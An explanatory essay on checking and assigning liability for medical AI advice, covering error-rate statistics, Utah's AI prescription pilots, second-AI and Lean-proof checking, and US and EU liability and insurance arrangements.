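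These figures assume that reviewers catch every error. If they miss half, a true rate of 6% looks like 3%, so both bounds double, to 6% and 1.2%. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones. People who sign up for a new app in its first week may be younger or have milder acne than those who join a year later.

A perfect record is unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If they disagree with 4%, the chance of no disagreements among 100 patients is less than 2%. Four disagreements among those patients would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 9%. The 3/n rule is therefore more likely to be useful for rarer errors, such as prescriptions that harm patients.

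Detecting very rare harms takes much larger samples. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has an early skin cancer that the system mistakes for acne. There is a 95% chance that none of the first 500 patients is affected. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, physicians would have to follow about 30,000 patients without finding a case. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. Even if somebody had checked those cases carefully for this mistake and found none, physicians could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about three in 10,000.

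Reviewing prescriptions afterwards is reasonable for most acne creams, because a physician who spots a mistake the next day can tell the patient to stop. A next-day review would not help the sepsis patient, who could be dead by then.

The weekly sample matters most when the system changes. Suppose Nolla treats 1,000 new patients a week and a physician checks 20 of them. If an update makes 5% of prescriptions wrong, about 50 patients get a wrong prescription in the first week, and the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If the update makes only 1% wrong, that chance is 18%. It would be safer to check every prescription again for a while after each significant update, since the earlier cases tested a different version.

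### When the reviewers disagree

The 3/n calculation requires someone to decide what counts as an error, and doctors often disagree. Another company, Doctronic, has been testing AI prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every case. They agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

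The 97% is inflated because only the renewals that the first physician questioned got a second opinion. Of every 100 renewals, both physicians questioned three and only the first questioned six. If the second physician had reviewed all 100 and also questioned nine, six of those would have been renewals that the first had approved. Both physicians would then have approved only 85.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on information its AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if a patient had misunderstood a question. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out in March that nobody planned an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one.

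In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that reviewers scored each disagreement for its risk to the patient. These scores are more informative than an agreement rate, which treats a missing laboratory result and a dangerous drug combination alike. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, none of the reported incidents rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

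The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians thought 31% of those referrals were overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That could spare patients a delay in getting their medicine, but the AI might also approve some renewals that the old version was right to refer. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes no figure for that risk, but reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned that companies may significantly change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it got at the start.

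An average error rate could be misleading here too, because Doctronic's system covers 191 drugs. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. If they found no errors, that would put the error rate for each class below about 1.2%. A review of only 250 prescriptions in total might include just one or two for some drugs and none for others.

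Staged supervision also depends on someone having a reason to act on what the reviews find. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system and bars its terms of service from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability, according to Stanford Law School.

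### Using a second AI as checker

Doctors' time is expensive, so a hospital might have a second AI system check every answer and ask a doctor to review only the disagreements. Suppose each system is wrong on 5% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only two or three questions, and the doctor reviews 95 disagreements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on about 26 questions, and the doctor reviews only about 48 disagreements. About ten times as many errors then go unreviewed because the systems agree on the wrong answer, yet the hospital might take the smaller number of disagreements as a good sign.

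Research suggests that language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

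Both studies tested models much weaker than today's, mostly on exam-style questions, so the overlap in models' errors may be different now. But both found that errors became more alike as models improved, so there is little reason to expect newer models to check each other well without special measures.

Asking a system to check its own answer is even less promising. Liu and colleagues point out that a model that has consistently learned an error will repeat it however many times someone asks. They also cite research in which models' 99% confidence ranges contained the right answer only about 65% of the time.

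A checker is more useful if it has information or a method that the first system lacks. If two AI systems read the same outdated body weight from a patient's record, they may both recommend the wrong amount of fluid. A simple program that compares the record with today's reading from the bed's built-in scale would catch the mistake. A program that looks up each citation in a legal database is a better check on a brief than a second chatbot's opinion. German checking engineers often make their own calculations for the same reason.

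The hospital can measure how much a second system adds by giving both systems past cases with known answers and counting the errors they share. For advice on treating sepsis, though, the hospital would rarely know the right answer. A second system can still help a busy doctor choose which cases to spend her ten minutes on, but if the two systems disagree about an immune pattern she doesn't understand, she is no better able to judge which is right.

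### Answers that come with a proof

Mathematicians can sometimes confirm an answer without trusting whoever found it or following their reasoning. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the mathematics papers OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with proofs written as computer code. Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved.

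Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives the example of a proof that twice the sum of the whole numbers up to n equals n(n + 1). The proof first confirms the formula for n = 0, where both sides are zero. It then shows that whenever the formula holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Going from n to n + 1 adds 2(n + 1) to the left side, and n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1) equals (n + 1)(n + 2), as the formula predicts. The kernel checks both parts, which together prove the formula for every n. It checks a proof with a million steps in the same way, even if nobody would want to read it.

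This can help even the best mathematicians. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked others to check one of his own theorems in Lean. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and still had "some small lingering doubts". A group of volunteers finished the check in 2022 and confirmed the theorem.

Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no mathematician can personally verify every result they need, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. With a computer-checked proof, they can build on the work of a stranger, even if that stranger is an AI system. A fluent but false explanation of a diagnosis can persuade a doctor, but a proof checker should reject a false proof however persuasive it is.

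The kernel checks only the statement written in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a person still has to read that statement and decide whether it matches the conjecture in the paper's title. If it doesn't, the result may be a true theorem about something else. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system that both translates a problem into Lean and proves it, so the AI can make a translation error that the kernel can't catch.

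Suppose a company proves that its software never recommends more than 10 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. The formal statement limits the dose to 10w, where w is the patient's weight. If the hospital's records give weight in pounds, w is about 154 for a 70-kilogram patient. The software may then recommend 1,540 milligrams, more than twice the safe limit of 700, even though the proof is valid.

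A reader should also confirm that the code contains no unproved steps. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and add their own assumptions as axioms. Computers can search for both. Checking what the statement means takes human judgement, but usually far less work than checking the proof, because the statement may be ten lines long and the proof ten thousand. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work this way. New problems get a careful review before they join the test, and software verifies the solutions.

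Diagnoses can't be proved like theorems because they don't follow from axioms. Whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour depends on what is in the patient's brain. A computer could prove that the patient's results meet the published criteria for a disease, but not that the laboratory tested the right blood sample or that everyone who meets the criteria has the disease.

Legal strategy depends on what a judge and an opponent will do, and on words such as "reasonable" that the court has yet to apply to the case. To prove that a client should win, someone would first have to formally define reasonable conduct, and the other side would dispute the definition. A computer can still prove narrower claims, such as that a tax calculation follows a stated set of rules.

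Engineering falls somewhere in between. A certificate could show that every bar in an unusual stadium roof satisfies the building code's formulas under the loads in the model, but it could not rule out the mistake at Hartford, where the real roof lacked braces shown in the model.

Medicine could make more use of such partial proofs. A hospital might require a proof that its sepsis system never recommends a drug the patient's record lists as an allergy, or a dose above a set limit. Those guarantees would be useful, but the advice to give less fluid would satisfy them even if it were wrong for the patient.

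## Who else could carry the liability?

Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to use an AI system that recommends drug doses. A flaw makes it recommend far too much of an antibiotic for one patient in 100,000. A doctor checks the inputs, sees no warning sign and follows the advice, and the overdose destroys the patient's kidneys. The patient's losses total $1,000,000, made up of $600,000 for medical care, $250,000 in lost earnings and $150,000 for pain and suffering.

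The doctor was not careless, so under ordinary negligence law she owes nothing. The loss stays with the patient and his health insurer unless he can prove that the hospital or the maker was careless. Most reform proposals would shift that loss to someone else.

### Who can best reduce the risk?

Many of these proposals rest on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can prevent accidents most cheaply. That party needs to know about the risk and be able to reduce it. The patient also needs a defendant who can pay.

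A doctor who treats 400 patients a year would see the antibiotic error once in 250 years, on average. A hospital with 20,000 patients a year would see it about once in five years and might put it down to bad luck. If the maker sold the system to 100 such hospitals, the error would cause about 20 injuries a year, and the maker could spot the pattern if the hospitals reported the injuries.

Suppose the maker could find and fix the flaw for $2 million, while each hospital would have to spend $300,000 a year on testing to catch it. If hospitals were liable, each would expect to pay about $200,000 a year for injuries, so the testing would cost more than it saved. If the maker were liable, it would expect to pay $20 million a year and would fix the flaw.

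Other errors are easier for the hospital or the doctor to prevent. If a hospital's records give weights in pounds and the system reads them as kilograms, the hospital can correct this cheaply, and the maker may never learn of it. The doctor may be the only person who can see that the patient weighs half what the screen shows. Calabresi's principle therefore assigns liability for different AI injuries to different parties.

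A large hospital can usually pay $1 million, but a start-up may have little money left by the time a patient wins a case. US doctors commonly carry malpractice insurance of $1 million per claim, so the doctor, who knows least about the system's flaws, may be the easiest person to collect from.

### The AMA's proposals

The AMA has supported a version of this principle for some time. An earlier policy, which Nashville Medical News reproduced, would align liability with whoever is "best positioned" to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm, and would make anyone who required the use of AI take on all applicable liability.

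In October 2026 the AMA published a fuller framework. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives distinct responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts.

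The AMA followed this in November with a policy described in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The policy calls for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required a particular product. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. In one of the AMA's examples, an AI product recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to verify those inputs.

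In the antibiotic case, the policy would make the hospital responsible because the hospital required the system, and the maker could be responsible too. But if the maker used the labelling tactic that Evans and Pasquale described, a doctor who relied on the software without reviewing its reasons might not be using it as intended. She would then lose the policy's protection in the very cases where she couldn't check the advice.

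Hospitals could also get around the rule on required tools by calling a system optional but scheduling so many patients per shift that no doctor could manage without it.

The proposals would benefit the AMA's members, and other bodies see doctors' responsibilities differently. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the doctor solely liable for harm from AI tools, whereas the AMA wanted "shared liability". Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the federation's emphasis on doctors and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

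In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill that is almost the reverse of the AMA's policy. It would protect developers from many claims over AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers published specified information about their systems. The professionals would remain responsible for their advice. If Congress protected both developers and professionals, the antibiotic patient could sue only the hospital.

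### Objections to shifting the loss

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well AI systems perform, because opaque systems make flaws hard to find. Under the AMA's policy, a hospital could have to pay for a flaw that it had no better chance of finding than its doctors did. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an opinion article in *JAMA*, discusses guidance from two influential US health organisations, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI. A doctor who is sued could use this guidance to argue that the hospital is responsible, which the article says puts hospitals in a difficult position.

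Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He said that in most states the health care provider is still liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that hospitals also fear agents could act outside the hospitals' protected systems and expose patients' records.

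Makers can object that they don't choose the patients or maintain the hospital's records. AdvaMed, the trade group for US device makers, has focused on regulation. It wants the FDA to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. But without monitoring after sale, the maker in the antibiotic example might never connect the 20 injuries, and the case for making it liable depends largely on its ability to connect them.

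If the law shields the doctor, the patient's lawyer loses an insured defendant and may have to prove what was wrong with the software. According to Medical Brief, a health news site, Cohen said that patients could struggle to get information about how an AI product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the product caused the harm. The doctor, hospital and maker may also blame one another.

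The cost of that extra proof could prevent many patients from suing. US injury lawyers typically take about a third of what the patient wins and nothing if the patient loses. Suppose proving that the software was defective costs $250,000 in experts' fees, which the lawyer pays upfront and recovers only by winning, and the chance of winning is 50%. On a $1,000,000 claim, the lawyer would make about $42,000 on average for what may be years of work. On a $600,000 claim, the lawyer would lose $25,000 on average and would probably refuse the case.

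### Defective software in Europe and California

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes claims against software makers easier. It holds makers strictly liable for defective products, and it counts software as a product whether it comes in a device or over the internet. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An older system can also be covered if an update substantially modifies it after that date.

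The patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes the steps that depend on technical evidence easier. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply with the order, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

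Another presumption is meant for complex technology. If the patient still finds it excessively difficult to prove his case after the maker has disclosed its evidence, he need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused his injury. The court then presumes whatever he couldn't fully prove, and the maker can try to rebut it. The antibiotic patient might succeed by showing that similar patients at other hospitals had received overdoses, without explaining what had gone wrong inside the model.

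Leaving the final decision to a doctor also protects the maker less than it does in the United States. If a defect and a doctor's carelessness together injure a patient, the maker still owes the patient full compensation, and no contract can take away the patient's claim. The maker may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital.

It is harder to say when wrong advice makes a system defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect every recommendation to be right. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective without proof that a particular one had failed. A patient could argue by analogy that a system is defective if it fails unusually often for people with a certain disease. A maker can still escape liability if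 nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may limit that defence.

The directive does little for lawyers' clients, because it covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses. If a lawyer follows an AI system's bad prediction and her client rejects a good settlement, the client can't use the directive to recover the loss.

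The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It covered fault-based claims, including those against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a hospital for choosing or supervising an AI system badly must therefore rely on national negligence law, without the help available in a claim against the maker.

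California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A hospital whose AI agent cancelled a patient's medicine couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. But the law creates no new grounds for suing, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame somebody else. In the antibiotic case, the doctor could still argue that she had relied on the system reasonably, and its maker that the decision was hers.

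### Making the hospital pay

Under enterprise liability, the patient sues the institution rather than the individual professional. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler argued for this in US medicine in 1994. The NHS works in a similar way, since trusts pay for the negligence of the doctors they employ. But many US doctors are independent contractors, so hospitals are not automatically liable for their mistakes.

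This form of enterprise liability changes who pays for negligence but still requires someone to have been negligent. The antibiotic patient would get nothing unless the hospital had been careless in choosing or monitoring the system. A stricter form would make the hospital pay for any injury the system caused.

Strict liability could discourage hospitals from using systems that save lives. In the earlier sepsis example, following the system meant six fewer deaths per 100 patients. Suppose ten patients survived who would have died under the usual treatment, but four died who would have survived. If the four families could prove this and each claimed $1 million, the hospital would owe $4 million, while a hospital that never bought the system would owe nothing for the ten it failed to save. Limiting liability to defects that someone could reasonably have found would reduce this problem, but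 it would also leave more patients uncompensated.

A hospital that pays for every mistake will also want more control over its doctors. The Clinton administration considered enterprise liability in 1993 but reduced it to a plan for pilot projects after doctors' groups and others objected. A hospital that uses AI might forbid doctors to overrule it without a colleague's approval. This rule would help patients if most overrides were mistakes, but harm them if doctors were catching real errors.

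### Compensation without fault

A no-fault fund pays injured patients whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme for accidents since 1974. It covers injuries from medical treatment, pays up to 80% of lost earnings, and generally bars patients from suing for compensation. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* argues for applying this approach to AI.

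Suppose a fund pays all of the antibiotic patient's medical costs and 80% of his lost earnings, but nothing for pain and suffering. He would receive $800,000. With one such injury per 100,000 patients, a levy of $8 per patient would cover the payments, though not the fund's running costs. The United States pays for vaccine injuries through a similar levy, a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

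A flat levy would give the maker no reason to fix the flaw. If the fund instead charged the maker for the 20 injuries its system caused each year, the bill would be $16 million, far more than the $2 million needed to fix the flaw.

The fund would still have to decide what caused each injury. A severe infection can damage the kidneys without any overdose, so the patient and the fund might need the same experts as in a lawsuit. A fund for AI injuries alone would also treat similar patients differently. It would pay $800,000 to a patient injured by a doctor's reasonable decision if the doctor had followed an AI system's advice, but nothing if the doctor had made the same decision alone.

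Covering all medical injuries would remove that unfairness but cost more. Researchers who reviewed New York hospital records from 1984 found that treatment had injured 3.7% of patients and that negligence had caused just over a quarter of those injuries. A fund covering all these injuries would have had almost four times as many eligible patients as negligence law.

### Contracts that move the bill

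A court may order one company to pay damages that another has agreed to cover through an indemnity clause in their contract. If the antibiotic patient wins $1,000,000 from the maker and the hospital has agreed to indemnify the maker, the hospital pays, even though only the maker can fix the flaw.

Caps on liability have a similar effect. Suppose a strict rule makes the hospital pay the patient $1 million, and the maker has promised to reimburse the hospital, but only up to one year's licence fee of $200,000. The hospital bears the other $800,000.

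Here is who finally bears the $1,000,000 under each arrangement. The doctor pays nothing in any of them because she wasn't careless.

| Arrangement | Hospital | Maker | Fund | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, nobody careless | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Product liability, defect proved | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Product liability, hospital indemnifies maker | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
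| Strict enterprise liability | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict enterprise liability, maker reimburses up to $200,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| No-fault fund | $0 | $0 | $800,000 | $200,000 |

Such clauses aren't always unfair. A hospital might accept more risk for a lower price, and it should bear the cost if it feeds the system bad data. But a small clinic has little power to negotiate with a large software company, and the patient has no say.

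A software company can cap what it owes a law firm, but the ABA's model rules forbid a lawyer to limit her malpractice liability to a client in advance unless the client has independent legal advice. If a firm's negligent use of AI costs a client $1,000,000, the firm may owe the client all of it and recover only a year's subscription fees from the software company.

### What insurers will cover

Liability helps the patient only if the person who owes the money can pay it. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including cover for professional mistakes. It rules out claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general business policies from January 2026.

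If a doctor carelessly ignored a warning sign and her policy had an exclusion like Berkley's, she would owe the $1,000,000 herself, and the patient might collect only a fraction of it. Insurers tend to avoid risks they can't estimate, and a single flaw in an AI system could also produce claims from hundreds of hospitals at once.

Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI. Doctronic, the company testing AI prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. According to Tanner, Anderson said this might be a sign that technology companies will share some of the liability. Anderson also said that Utah was considering such an arrangement.

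Renewing prescriptions is easier to insure than open-ended medical advice, because the list of drugs is fixed and the company can count the outcomes. If a serious injury costs the insurer $1,000,000 and one renewal in a million causes such an injury, the insurer needs $1 per renewal to cover the claims. At a rate of one in 50,000, it needs $20. By the 3/n rule, the insurer would need about 150,000 renewals without a serious injury to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 50,000, so early premiums depend heavily on guesswork.

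In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling insurance against AI systems performing worse than expected, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. This gives customers a reason to have their systems assessed and monitored. But if a system was right 95% of the time when the insurer assessed it and its accuracy hasn't dropped, the insurance wouldn't pay out when one of the expected errors harms a patient.

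### What a shield for doctors would cost

A doctor who can't be sued has less reason to look for warning signs. Suppose an AI system gives harmful advice about 20 of 1,000 patients, and in eight of those cases a careful doctor could see a warning sign, such as a wrong weight. If she spends two minutes checking each patient's inputs, about 33 hours in all, she notices six of the eight signs and prevents six injuries. If the law protected her whether or not she checked, she could skip those 33 hours of work and owe no damages for the six injuries.

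Doctors have reasons besides liability to be careful, including concern for their patients and fear of losing their licences. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied US military hospitals, where patients on active duty couldn't sue for negligence but relatives treated there could. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits cut spending on inpatient care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This weakens the case that doctors need the threat of a lawsuit to practise safely. But the study concerned ordinary treatment. A busy doctor might be quicker to stop checking the inputs of a system that is nearly always right, because that work is duller.

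A narrower law could protect the doctor only in the 12 cases without a warning sign. But she would usually owe nothing in those cases, since reasonable reliance is already a defence to negligence. The law would mainly help by letting a judge dismiss such claims early, before the doctor faced jurors who might assume she should have caught the error.

Even that benefit depends on whether the judge can tell which cases had a warning sign, and the patient and doctor often disagree about that. If the hospital kept a copy of the screen the doctor saw, a wrong weight would be easy to prove. Deciding whether an unusual dose was itself a warning sign would still require expert witnesses and perhaps a trial.
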